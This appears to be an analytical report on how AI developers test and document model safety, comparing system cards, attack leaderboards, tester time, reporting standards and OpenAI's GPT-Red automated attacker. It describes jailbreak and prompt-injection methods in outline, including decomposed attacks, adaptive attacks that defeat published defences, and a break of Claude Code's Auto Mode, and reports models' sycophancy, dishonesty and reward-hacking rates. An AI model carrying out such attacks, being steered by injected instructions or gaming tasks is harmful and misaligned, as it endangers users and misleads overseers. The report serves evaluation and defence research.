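The company also published some unflattering results, which suggests that it didn't choose its tests only to advertise the model. Grok 4.1's dishonesty rate on one benchmark was 0.46 or 0.49, depending on the mode, compared with 0.43 for Grok 4. Its score for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, rose from 0.07 to at least 0.19.

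xAI's later cards are longer. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) covers malicious use, loss of control, and dangerous capabilities in weapons, hacking and manipulation. The Grok 4.1 card dealt with both cyber and biological risks by page 4. In the *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, the section on cyber capabilities and safeguards starts on page 19 and lists two tests. In the Grok 4.6 card, it starts on page 28 and lists four.

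The Future of Life Institute criticised xAI for publishing no tests of whether its models could speed up AI research, and the Grok 4.5 card has a section with two such tests. The sections on cyber and biological risks in both newer cards have "capabilities and safeguards" in their headings, but the tests they list are mostly familiar measures of ability, such as the Virology Capabilities Test and WMDP. xAI's cards have clearly grown, but the growth is easier to show for dangerous capability than for security.

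### Developers that publish no such tests

The Future of Life Institute found nothing on safety evaluations in DeepSeek's 22-page report on R1, published in 2025. In 2026, it also found no dangerous-capability tests for DeepSeek's V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral Large 3. Z.ai told the institute that it had run its final safety evaluations of GLM-5 on the released version and had not commissioned outside testing before release. The company published no details of the evaluations.

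GLM-5's technical report does include one relevant number, a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real software. The institute notes that Z.ai did not present the score as part of a risk assessment. Anthropic used the same benchmark to judge the cyber risk of Claude Opus 4.7.

These companies may have run tests without publishing them. Chinese rules require providers to complete security assessments before they offer generative AI services to the public, and a recommended national standard describes how to do them. Chinese developers may therefore have given a regulator results that they never published. The institute adds that no binding national rule in China specifically covers risks such as AI-assisted weapons development, so the assessments may not include tests for those risks.

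Open weights also change what a developer can usefully test. A company that runs its model on its own servers can add filters, watch for suspicious accounts and attack the whole system to find weaknesses. Someone who downloads a model can run it without the filters, and Chae and colleagues point out that the developer usually has no practical way to monitor how it is used after that. The developer can still test whether the model refuses harmful requests under attack and how easily further training removes the refusals. Meta and Google both released open models with relatively detailed safety documentation, so openness alone does not explain why some model cards are shorter.

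The institute's index does not include Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. Its findings about DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba may not apply to Moonshot, especially since documentation varies so much between companies.

### What leaderboards rank

Outside tests can partly make up for results a developer doesn't publish, but the best-known ranking sites mostly measure capability. Stanford HAI counts Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI's Benchmarking Hub and Arena among these sites.

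The main rankings include few safety tests partly because some safety qualities are difficult to rank. A measure of fairness that suits a hiring tool may make no sense in a hospital. Stanford HAI considers this less of a problem for refusals and jailbreak resistance, which apply to models more uniformly, so this difficulty does not explain why the rankings have so few attack tests.

Artificial Analysis does rank one kind of reliability. Its AA-Omniscience test has 6,000 questions in six fields, including law and health. Models gain points for correct answers, lose points for wrong ones and lose nothing for declining to answer. In the results that Stanford HAI reproduces, hallucination rates for 26 models ranged from 22% to 94%. The test is useful to a buyer, but it doesn't include deliberate attempts to make the model fail.

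Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is much closer to a security leaderboard. In early December 2026 it had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Two benchmarks, each covering 54 models, test safeguards against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons, in single messages and longer conversations. Another covers indirect prompt injection. The tracker also measures behavior outside security, including sycophancy and reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task.

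| Model, November 2026 | Chemical safeguards broken | Biological safeguards broken | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The first two columns give the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If attempts were independent, the chance of breaking the chemical safeguards at least once in fifteen attempts would be about 19% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 59% for Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts are rarely independent, so the true figures are probably lower.

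The tracker shows how Gemini compares with GPT on the same attacks, even if Google publishes only a one-page summary. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they do not end up in training data, which makes the scores harder to inflate but prevents outsiders from checking the questions. The firm also has some connection to the companies it ranks, since Anthropic and OpenAI both use its attacks in their own system cards.

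Gray Swan collects new attacks through public competitions. In the competition held from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models and succeeded 157,308 times (2.8%). Success rates ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, broke any model, and they averaged 133 successes each. A model's rate in such a contest therefore depends heavily on how many skilled attackers choose to work on it.

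## How much work stands behind the published tests

Gray Swan published the number of entrants and attempts in its November competition. Developers rarely publish such figures for their own tests. The few available since 2025 cover some outside teams, a public contest and one very large computing run. They suggest that the length of a test's write-up in a system card is a poor guide to the work behind it, even among one company's attack tests.

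### Who runs the tests

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, presented at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, classed 68% of 519 cited evaluations as internal and traced who funded the evaluators. The roughly 166 evaluations not classed as internal average about two per card across 75 system cards. The same outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and developers fund some of the evaluators that test their models. The rest of the money comes largely from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources.

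If a few organisations serve most developers, developers with launches in the same week may compete for the same testers. An evaluator with few clients also has a reason to keep them, although that doesn't mean its results are wrong.

The 68% combines all kinds of evaluation, so it doesn't show whether developers use outsiders more for attack tests than for capability tests. Two of the six sections on attack tests in Anthropic's September 2026 card describe outside work. That share is close to the study's overall figure, but one card isn't enough to settle the question.

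The study also counts evaluations rather than hours, so a 20-hour exercise and a 1,000-hour contest can each count once. It averages about seven evaluations per card, while Anthropic's September card has 34 sections on capability benchmarks alone, so the study must either count in units larger than those sections or include many short cards.

### How long testers get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply reduced the time and resources it spent on safety testing. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Chivers (2025) wrote in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* that the time had fallen from months to days. Testers had six months for GPT-4 but less than a week for o3.

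One person involved with o3 said that OpenAI "had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important", as quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. Another said that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. If so, a team with only a few days to test would probably have missed them.

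The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* also describes two complaints the sources made about method. OpenAI had promised to train special versions of its models to see how much they could help with, for example, a biological weapon, but had done so only with older, less capable models. It also tested checkpoints, which are versions saved before training is complete, instead of the final model.

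OpenAI replied that automation had made testing faster and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR, which tested o3 and the smaller o4-mini before release, also said it had relatively little time compared with earlier models. METR expected that more work would have produced higher scores.

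The six months and the few days aren't exactly comparable. OpenAI says GPT-4's six months included safety research and revisions as well as testing. Calendar time also doesn't show how much labour was involved, since an automated test can do in a night what took a team weeks in 2022. But automation helps most with existing tests, and less with finding unexpected dangers.

The missing tests on specially trained models would have measured dangerous capability. The reports don't say how the cuts affected attack testing or how long OpenAI spent on o3's coding and mathematics benchmarks. They therefore support the claim that safety testing got less time, but they don't show whether capability testing got more.

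The o3 card has 16 pages on dangerous capabilities, about half of its length. The GPT-4 documents have about 16 pages on harm, bias and dangerous capabilities combined. By this rough comparison, the number of pages did not fall, even if testing time fell from months to days, as the Financial Times reported.

Anthropic's outside testers had little time too. They had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues argue that with three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. A longer period can delay a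 release, and the model may change so much in the meantime that the evaluators end up testing the wrong version.

The value of an hour of testing also depends on the evaluator's access to the model. Most outside evaluators have black-box access, so they can send the model requests and read its answers. With grey-box access they can see some of its internal signals or train it further on their own data, and with white-box access they can examine and change its internal workings. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which testers with deeper access found dangerous behaviour that questioning alone had missed. A week of white-box testing may therefore find more than a month of black-box testing.

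### Hours and attempts in Anthropic's 2026 cards

Anthropic gives unusually specific figures for attacks on the cyber safeguards of Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. It ran a public bug bounty with Gray Swan, a contest that pays people who find flaws. By 5 June the contest had received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took roughly 1,000 hours, or about 36 seconds each. Participants found two jailbreaks that worked on single tasks and none that worked on most tasks.

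Participants in the public contest attacked Claude Opus 4.8 fitted with similar safeguards, not Fable 5. A private contest on Fable 5 received 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. People in both contests faced two restrictions that real attackers may not: they had no direct programming access, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after a block.

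Outside firms did the rest of the listed work, also mostly on Opus 4.8. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get the model to help with ransomware and failed. Trajectory Labs needed five days to adapt an earlier jailbreak to the launch version of the safeguards. It spent roughly five more days on a technique for finding a universal jailbreak, without success.

If one person worked eight hours on each of those days, the listed work totals about 1,100 hours, including a little over two days by the UK AI Security Institute. But according to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said before the launch that the US government, the institute and other organisations had spent thousands of hours on red teaming. Even if "thousands" means only 2,000, the card does not itemise about 900 of those hours. Larger teams at the named firms might explain some of the gap.

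Three of the exercises in Anthropic's June and September cards have both an hour count and their own passage of text, so readers can compare the hours worked on each with the length of its passage.

| Attack test | Hours | Words in the card | Words per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty, June | about 1,000 | about 350 | 0.35 |
| 10a Labs, June | about 20 | about 45 | 2.3 |
| Trajectory Labs, September | about 74 | about 265 | 3.6 |

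Anthropic wrote about ten times as much text per hour of Trajectory Labs' work as per hour of the bug bounty. The actual gap is slightly larger, because the 350 words also cover the private contest. Page counts can track effort over time only if the number of words per hour of testing is stable, but it varies tenfold within one class of test at one company, in cards less than three months apart. If Anthropic replaced a 1,000-hour public contest with 100 hours of specialist work, the number of words might hardly change.

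The length of a test's published account depends more on what the testers found than on how many hours they worked, so a weaker safeguard can lead to more pages on security than a strong one. In September, Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs sent similar numbers of requests, but the account of 10a Labs' work is only about 30 words long. Trajectory Labs had reported 11 possible breaks of the safeguards, and Anthropic explained why it considered none of them serious. In one, the model had only found and fixed a flaw, which company policy allows. In the other ten, the testers had split an attack into requests that each looked harmless. Four of those ended in a working exploit, always with help from a second, weaker model. 10a Labs found nothing it could turn into a weapon, so there was little to explain.

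The UK AI Security Institute did both kinds of testing for the June card. It measured Mythos 5's hacking ability using early versions of the model and reported results on three simulated networks, one of which the model attacked ten times. It tested Fable 5's safeguards on the final launch version and was still attacking them when Anthropic released the model. Within a few hours its testers had a jailbreak that worked on single questions. After about two more days they could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack. The institute described these as interim results from "a compressed testing window" and warned against treating the time taken as a measure of the safeguards' strength.

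Some of this imbalance may be hard to avoid. Testers can measure a model's skills on an early version, but they can't attack the final safeguards until developers have built them. Attack testing then falls in the last days before a launch, when delays are most inconvenient.

### Money, computing and staff

Prize money is one of the few public figures on spending, but it is a poor measure of the work done. Developments Today's *A bug bounty aimed at biology risk* (2026) describes a contest in which OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's biology safeguards. To win, a participant had to find a single prompt that made the model answer five forbidden questions in a new conversation without triggering moderation. OpenAI pays the top prize only if someone succeeds, whether people spend hours or weeks trying. Anthropic decided to continue its private contest with hourly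 pay, which would be a better measure, but its card gives neither the rate nor the hours.

The largest computing figure is the 700,000 GPU hours that OpenAI reported for automated jailbreak searches on GPT-5.6, equal to 1,000 chips running for 29 days. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra gives no such total. For hacking benchmarks, Anthropic reports how many times it ran the model. On ExploitBench, the model made five attempts at each of 41 browser flaws under two sets of conditions, for a total of 410 runs. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks. ExploitGym has 869 tasks with a limit of up to six hours each, so one attempt at every task could take at most about 5,200 hours. Most of that running time needs no staff, so it isn't comparable with 74 hours of expert work.

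Developers publish team sizes even less often. The 2023 staff credits for GPT-4 are still the most detailed head count among the documents compared here. Anthropic's 2026 cards say that workers hired through data platforms help with adversarial testing, but not how many or for how long.

| Measure | Attack testing | Dangerous-capability testing | Ordinary capability testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | a little over 2 days for the UK institute's interim results on Fable 5 | 1 week for outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none known |
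| Staff hours | about 1,000 in a public contest; 20 and 74 at outside firms | none known | none known |
| Attempts or runs | about 100,000 in the contest | 410 on ExploitBench; 1,507 on CyberGym | tasks and attempts for some benchmarks |
| Computing | 700,000 GPU hours for GPT-5.6 | none known | none known |
| Money | top prize of $25,000 | none known | none known |

Attack testing takes up the fewest pages of the three, yet developers disclose the most about the effort behind it. One likely reason is that readers can't judge a claim that nobody broke a safeguard unless they know how hard people tried, whereas they can interpret a coding score about as well without knowing how long the company took to produce it. Developers disclose little about the effort behind capability testing, so outsiders can't calculate the ratio between the two kinds of effort for any model.

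### Work that never reaches the page

A company may run a capability benchmark many times before publishing a score. Anthropic saves snapshots of a model during training and, unless it states otherwise, reports results from the final one. Suppose a developer ran a 500-task benchmark three times on each of 40 snapshots. The card would report those 60,000 task runs in one line. Counting pages can therefore understate the computing used for capability testing.

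The card also omits the labour of building a benchmark. Researchers at four universities and research institutes built ExploitGym with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A developer that helped build a benchmark may have spent months on it, while one that runs the finished benchmark needs little staff time, but both would report their scores in the same way.

In other cases, there was less new work than the page suggests. Anthropic's June and September cards describe the Firefox hacking test in almost the same words and at about the same length. The company reran the test for the new model but didn't have to design it again.

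Developers have a particular reason to keep reports on attack testing short. Charnock and colleagues note that ways around a safeguard, and weaknesses in the filters that screen requests, could help attackers if they leaked. Anthropic says only that the jailbreak Trajectory Labs spent five days adapting involved a custom harness (the software that runs the model) and repeated iteration. A fuller account would be more useful to researchers, but also to criminals. The same is true of some tests of biological or cyber capability, but not of ordinary scores in mathematics or office work.

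Cards also cover testing only up to a certain date. The UK institute's attack on Fable 5 and Anthropic's bug bounty both continued after the June card came out. Page counts will not include that later work unless the company updates the card or reports the results with its next model.

### How much outsiders can check

Readers could estimate the work behind a test from its method if the card gave enough detail for someone else to repeat it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined how close three companies came to this by comparing the cards for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge. For most tests, two analysts scored the report independently and then settled disagreements in a group. The companies could object before the results became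 final.

Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least in part by at least one card, and eight of those were met in full. No card met the other seven. None showed a sample question, described in full how testers drew out the model's best performance, or stated in advance what result would prove the company's conclusion wrong.

Longer cards did not clearly report tests more fully. Anthropic's card had 36 pages on dangerous capabilities, OpenAI's had 16 and Google's had 8. Anthropic at least partly met 11 of 23 applicable STREAM criteria on its best-reported test, OpenAI met 11 of 20 on one of its tests, and Google never met more than 5 of 19. The comparison is rough because the page counts include cyber risk and other subjects that STREAM doesn't cover.

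Reed and colleagues also show how a missing detail can change a conclusion. In OpenAI's card, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on an easier version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's makers asked both models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of the card alone would have missed this improvement. OpenAI could not have followed the makers' recommended method, because they published it only after the card came out.

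STREAM's first version leaves out red teaming, so Reed and colleagues can show how well companies document some dangerous-capability tests, but there is no matching score for attack tests.

A later review, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, covered a whole card. Simula, a research centre in Norway, compared the June card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results because these depended on internal software, private methods, large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. Capability scores are therefore often hard to check, even though they are easy to compare. Simula found similar problems at OpenAI and Google, and said Anthropic disclosed more than either about rival models and about test questions that had leaked into training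 data.

Simula also argues that Anthropic reported several safety declines quietly, under a reassuring headline, but the evidence for this is mixed. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Mythos 5 responded appropriately in 54% of cases without standing instructions, compared with 70% for Mythos Preview. Each figure has a margin of error of about 14 points. Anthropic mentions a decline in this area in its opening summary. Simula also says that resistance to prompt injection fell, but this depends on the test and on the model chosen for comparison. In Anthropic's results, Mythos 5 falls between two earlier models on coding and computer use but has the company's best result yet on an outside benchmark.

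*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) checked reporting on a much larger scale, with about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt format or the limit on answer length. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the outsider's records included 16.6% of these settings and the developer's included none. Only one party had published a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half of these groups of results. Some gaps may come from how the researchers collected the data, but a reader who relied on the same public records would face them too.

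Outsiders with access to the company itself could learn things that they can't learn from any card. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most outside evaluators have not had access to developers' live internal systems. They usually see only the model they receive, not the company's unpublished tests. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write that contracts for deeper access are usually private, and that developers can strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether the results are published.

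### What reporting standards would reveal

Researchers have proposed several standards for reporting evaluations. Most would make a result easier to interpret, but only some would show how much work the evaluation took.

| Proposal | What it asks for | What it would show about effort |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | test design, grading, model version, results and their interpretation | number of runs; time allowed for interpreting results before release |
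| Audit Cards | evaluators' identity, scope, method, access and resources, integrity, review | time, computing, funding and pay |
| Evaluation Cards | details of a test from design to publication | settings and records of runs, but little about labour |
| AI Evaluator Forum's conditions | rules on model access, pay and recusal | whether outsiders could work independently |
| Frontier AI auditing | confidential company records and staff interviews | how a company divides its computing, visible mainly to auditors |

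Audit Cards would reveal the most to the public. Staufer and colleagues ask evaluators to state what access, time, computing and funding they had, who chose them and how they were paid. Evaluators disclosed these items least of all those the team looked for in 20 existing reports. On a scale from 0 to 2, the reports averaged 1.25 for explaining what the evaluators tested, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for integrity, which covers selection and pay. No report scored a 2 for either access and resources or integrity.

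Evaluation Cards would reveal less about effort because Reuel and colleagues fill in most fields automatically from public material, to avoid giving evaluators another form to complete. Decisions that leave no published trace, such as pilot runs or changes made during a test, go into separate records. This makes the system easier to adopt, but pilot runs and abandoned attempts are a large part of what a measure of effort would need to count.

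The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, published its minimum conditions in 2025. Dave and colleagues note that they cover access to the model, recusal over conflicts of interest, and pay that depends on the outcome. Charnock and colleagues quote the requirement for "sufficient technical access" to whatever the evaluator is assessing. An outside team could meet all of these conditions with only two days to work.

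Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to see more than any public form would show. Auditors would get confidential material in proportion to what an audit covers, including how the company allocates its computing. An auditor with those records could compare spending on capability and security directly. The public would probably get a summary, because the full records could expose trade secrets or weaknesses in the safeguards.

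These standards could reveal the balance between capability and security testing only if they applied to both. Audit Cards are meant for formal evaluations, so a developer could fill one in for every red-team exercise and none for the coding benchmarks it runs each night during training. Readers would then know how many hours went into attacking the model, but not whether that was a large or small share of the company's testing.

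## What automated attackers do to the cost and value of security tests

Counts of testers and hours measure only the attacks that people carry out. In July 2026 OpenAI described GPT-Red, an AI model it had trained to attack other models. A company with such a model can run far more attack tests without hiring anyone or publishing a longer report. More tests improve security only if the developer fixes the weaknesses they reveal and the fixes also work against attackers it did not test against. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is fairly good on the first condition and mixed on the second.

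### How GPT-Red works

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives two reasons for building the program. First, human red-team exercises take a long time to design and run, and they don't produce enough attacks, or enough variety, to train a model on. Second, OpenAI's older tests had become too easy. Its newest model scored above 97% on several benchmarks of prompt injection in developer tools and web browsing.

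OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, a method in which models improve by competing with each other. GPT-Red gets a scenario, a goal such as extracting private data, and control of one part of what the target model reads, such as the body of an email or a banner on a web page. It sends an attack, sees how the target responds, and revises the attack. GPT-Red earns a reward when an attack succeeds. The defending models earn one when they resist the attack and finish their original task, so they can't earn rewards by refusing everything. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop working and GPT-Red has to find new ones.

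*GPT-Red*, the technical paper by Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), adds that an attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow set of tricks, so OpenAI used a varied group of defenders. OpenAI had already used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to automate attacks on its browser agent, as described in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025).

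### The measured gains and their baselines

Some of OpenAI's results concern indirect prompt injection, the kind discussed so far. Others concern direct prompt injection, in which a message to the model tries to override higher-priority instructions. Tests of either kind are security tests.

| Measure | Result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios in which indirect attacks on GPT-5.1 succeeded | 84% for GPT-Red | 13% for human red-teamers |
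| Failures on OpenAI's hardest direct benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol has one-sixth as many | OpenAI's best released model four months earlier |
| Success rate of one class of direct attack, found by an early GPT-Red | below 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol | up to 95% or more against GPT-5.1 |
| Success rate of GPT-Red's direct attacks | 0.05% against GPT-5.6 Sol | higher for earlier models |

GPT-Red outperforms people partly because it could try its attacks on the target before submitting one. GPT-5.5, which had no special training in attack, roughly matched the human red-teamers when it wrote a single attack without testing it on the target, and did much better when it could test first. Wallace and colleagues also warn that GPT-Red isn't better than people at everything, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it misses.

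The 0.05% figure needs more caution because OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so it measures resistance to a familiar attacker. The researchers kept some of the strongest attacks, and whole sets of scenarios, out of training. In tests on this held-out material, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the set. Grading errors account for some of the failures, but the gap is too wide for the 0.05% to describe the model's resistance in general.

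OpenAI reports that the training did not reduce the model's ordinary capabilities or make it refuse more legitimate requests. GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, long conversations and attacks that use images, so the gains are best established for prompt injection in text.

### What automation does to measures of effort

Security testing now needs fewer people because computing has replaced much of the labour. The GPT-Red paper has 18 authors, whereas OpenAI's credits for GPT-4 listed about 60 employees as adversarial testers, though an author list may leave out people who helped.

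OpenAI says it trained GPT-Red with roughly as much computing as it used for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models. This is the closest public comparison of security work and capability work in the same unit. It covers only training, though, and the reinforcement learning for the GPT-5 models also includes safety tasks. It excludes the computing OpenAI spends on benchmarks and on the earlier stage of training in which a model learns from text.

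The number of attempts is now a poor measure of the labour behind a test. In Anthropic's public contest in June 2026, people spent about 1,000 hours making 100,000 attempts. A company running 1,000 copies of an attack program, each making one attempt a minute, would produce 1.44 million attempts in a day.

Counting scenarios has a similar problem. OpenAI made most of GPT-Red's training scenarios by converting tasks it used to train capabilities, for example by letting the attacker edit one file in a coding task. A developer with 10,000 coding tasks could turn them into 10,000 attack scenarios at modest cost. Its count of security tests would then rise whenever it added coding tasks, even if nobody gave security more attention.

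People still choose the attacker's goals, decide which attacks are realistic and check the graders. When OpenAI replayed a set of human attacks against GPT-5.6, the only apparent success turned out on inspection to be a grading mistake. The hours people spend on this work may be a better sign of careful testing than the number of attacks.

### How many tries the attacker gets

Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

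1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

If a model resists 99% of attacks and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in 10 attempts and over 99% in 500. An attacker who needs only one success can therefore expect to break the model with enough attempts, provided nobody intervenes.

If each independent attempt has a small probability p of success, an attacker needs about 0.69/p attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. That is 69 attempts at a 1% success rate and nearly 1,400 at 0.05%, the rate for GPT-Red's direct attacks. Cutting the success rate by a factor of 20 means an attacker needs 20 times as many attempts, but if automation makes each attempt 20 times cheaper, the attack costs the same as before.

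Real attempts aren't independent, because some targets are much weaker than others and some attackers are much better. If one scenario in 100 always breaks and the other 99 never do, the average success rate is 1%, but 100 attempts at a randomly chosen scenario still have only a 1% chance of producing even one success. In Gray Swan's November contest, 2.8% of attempts succeeded and the average entrant made more than 1,200 attempts, yet about three-quarters of the entrants never broke a model.

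An attacker that can see why one attempt failed can improve the next, which raises its chance of eventually breaking the system. Wallace and colleagues gave the same attacking model a fixed number of queries and compared separate attempts with a sequence in which it could build on earlier results. The model succeeded more often in the sequence, and this advantage grew with the number of queries. In the extreme case, an attacker might always fail 99 times and then succeed on the hundredth attempt. Its average success rate would be 1% per attempt, but its chance of a break within 100 attempts would be 100%.

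If 100 attempts each succeed 1% of the time on average, the chance that at least one of them succeeds can be anywhere from 1% to 100%. A reader therefore needs to know both how many attempts the attacker had and whether it could learn from earlier ones.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Stanford HAI's AI Index reports that most models were rated "good" or "very good" in normal use on AILuminate, a safety benchmark covering 12 kinds of hazard. Under jailbreak attempts, performance fell in every model according to the report's highlights, but in nearly every model according to its main text.

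MLCommons, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports in *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* that 35 of 39 text models received a lower grade under attack and that the average safety score fell by 19.81 percentage points. It also reports that no model's jailbreak score equalled its normal safety rating, so the other four models probably lost points without losing a grade.

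These falls may understate the problem, because MLCommons used public jailbreaks that were already widely known. The test is also static, so a developer could train a model to resist those jailbreaks and improve its score while leaving it vulnerable to new ones. The published chart identifies models by number rather than name, so buyers can't use it to choose between them.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. The team adapted to each defence by choosing the attack they thought most likely to work, using programs that search for better wording, models trained with reinforcement learning, or people. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

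Two of the defences add emphasis to the prompt, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the user's request after the untrusted material. A benchmark's fixed attacks had a success rate as low as 1%. A search program that revised its attacks against each defence raised the rate above 95%. In a contest, more than 500 participants found 265 successful attacks on the first defence and 178 on the second.

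Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers large amounts of computing because they wanted to know whether a defence could hold, not how much computing it would take to break. A defence that fails this test could still deter a casual attacker. They also tested each defence separately, while companies usually combine several. The results are strong evidence against trusting a low score on a fixed list of attacks, but weaker evidence about the safeguards on a commercial product.

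Their view of automation became outdated sooner. In October 2025 they wrote that human experts routinely outperformed automated attacks, which were slow and expensive. Nine months later, GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than people did.

A simple change in an attack's format can alter a model's score. Cisco, which sells security products, compared attacks in a single message with attacks spread over a conversation. Using a conversation raised the success rate from 2.74% to 24.68% against GPT-5.4 and from 18.10% to 73.35% against Gemini 3 Pro, but lowered it by almost 35 percentage points against Amazon's Nova Lite. A single-message test could therefore rank these models in the wrong order for someone worried about long conversations.

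### The test of Claude Code's Auto Mode

Auto Mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, replaces most requests for the user's approval with an automated check that blocks risky actions. It became the default for new sessions on several paid plans on 14 August 2026. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, with 72 scenarios of indirect prompt injection run ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5, and the result was the same for Claude Fable 5 and Sonnet 5.

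Twelve days after the change, the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who blogs as wunderwuzzi, published *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026). When he asked the agent to summarise a website he controlled, it ran his code in 60% to 80% of a small number of runs. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the main attack worked in three of five runs, and that two versions of another worked in three of five and four of five.

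Three successes in five runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 15% to 95%. Even so, chance alone is very unlikely to explain the difference between the two tests. If all 720 attempts had been independent, zero successes would put the true rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. At a rate of 0.4%, the probability of three or more successes in five runs is less than one in a million.

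The ten runs of each scenario were not fully independent, so the true sample size may be closer to 72. That would raise the upper limit to about 4%, still far below Rehberger's results. More importantly, either limit applies only to attacks like those Trajectory Labs used, which it had optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Rehberger designed his attacks for Opus 5 in Auto Mode.

His percentages also have a different meaning, because they show how often a finished attack worked and exclude the attempts he made while developing it. A customer can conclude from a 60% rate that at least one skilled person could build an attack that usually worked, but not that 60% of malicious websites would succeed.

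The commissioned test was also a weak test of Auto Mode, because there were almost no successful attacks for it to prevent. With the automated check switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, or about twice in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three models. Anthropic acknowledges that the results mainly measure the underlying models and that Auto Mode does not eliminate risk. It also defends the new default by citing a study in which 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while Auto Mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

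GPT-5.6 Sol went through the Trajectory Labs test as well, so its results can be set beside those from other attackers.

| Attack on GPT-5.6 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Human attacks from a 2025 contest, replayed | 0% |
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red attacking in the 2025 contest's scenarios | under 4% |
| Trajectory Labs, with OpenAI's automatic review | 5.83% |
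| Trajectory Labs, without it | 19.03% |
| Gray Swan's fixed attacks, at least one success in 15 tries | 27.0% |

The tasks and settings differ, so the table doesn't rank the attackers. But a company could accurately report anything from 0% to 27% for this model, depending on the test.

### Whether fixed tests still help to compare versions

Defenders of static tests can reply that the tests are useful for comparing versions of a model, even if they don't predict what a determined attacker would achieve. Each version faces the same attacks under the same conditions. The test is cheap to repeat, and an outsider with the list of attacks can check the result. If the success rate falls from 20% to 5%, the new version handles those attacks better, and if it rises, the developer may have broken something. An adaptive test lacks this advantage when the attacker changes too, because a success rate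 of 10% two years in a row could mean that neither the model nor the attacker improved, or that both did.

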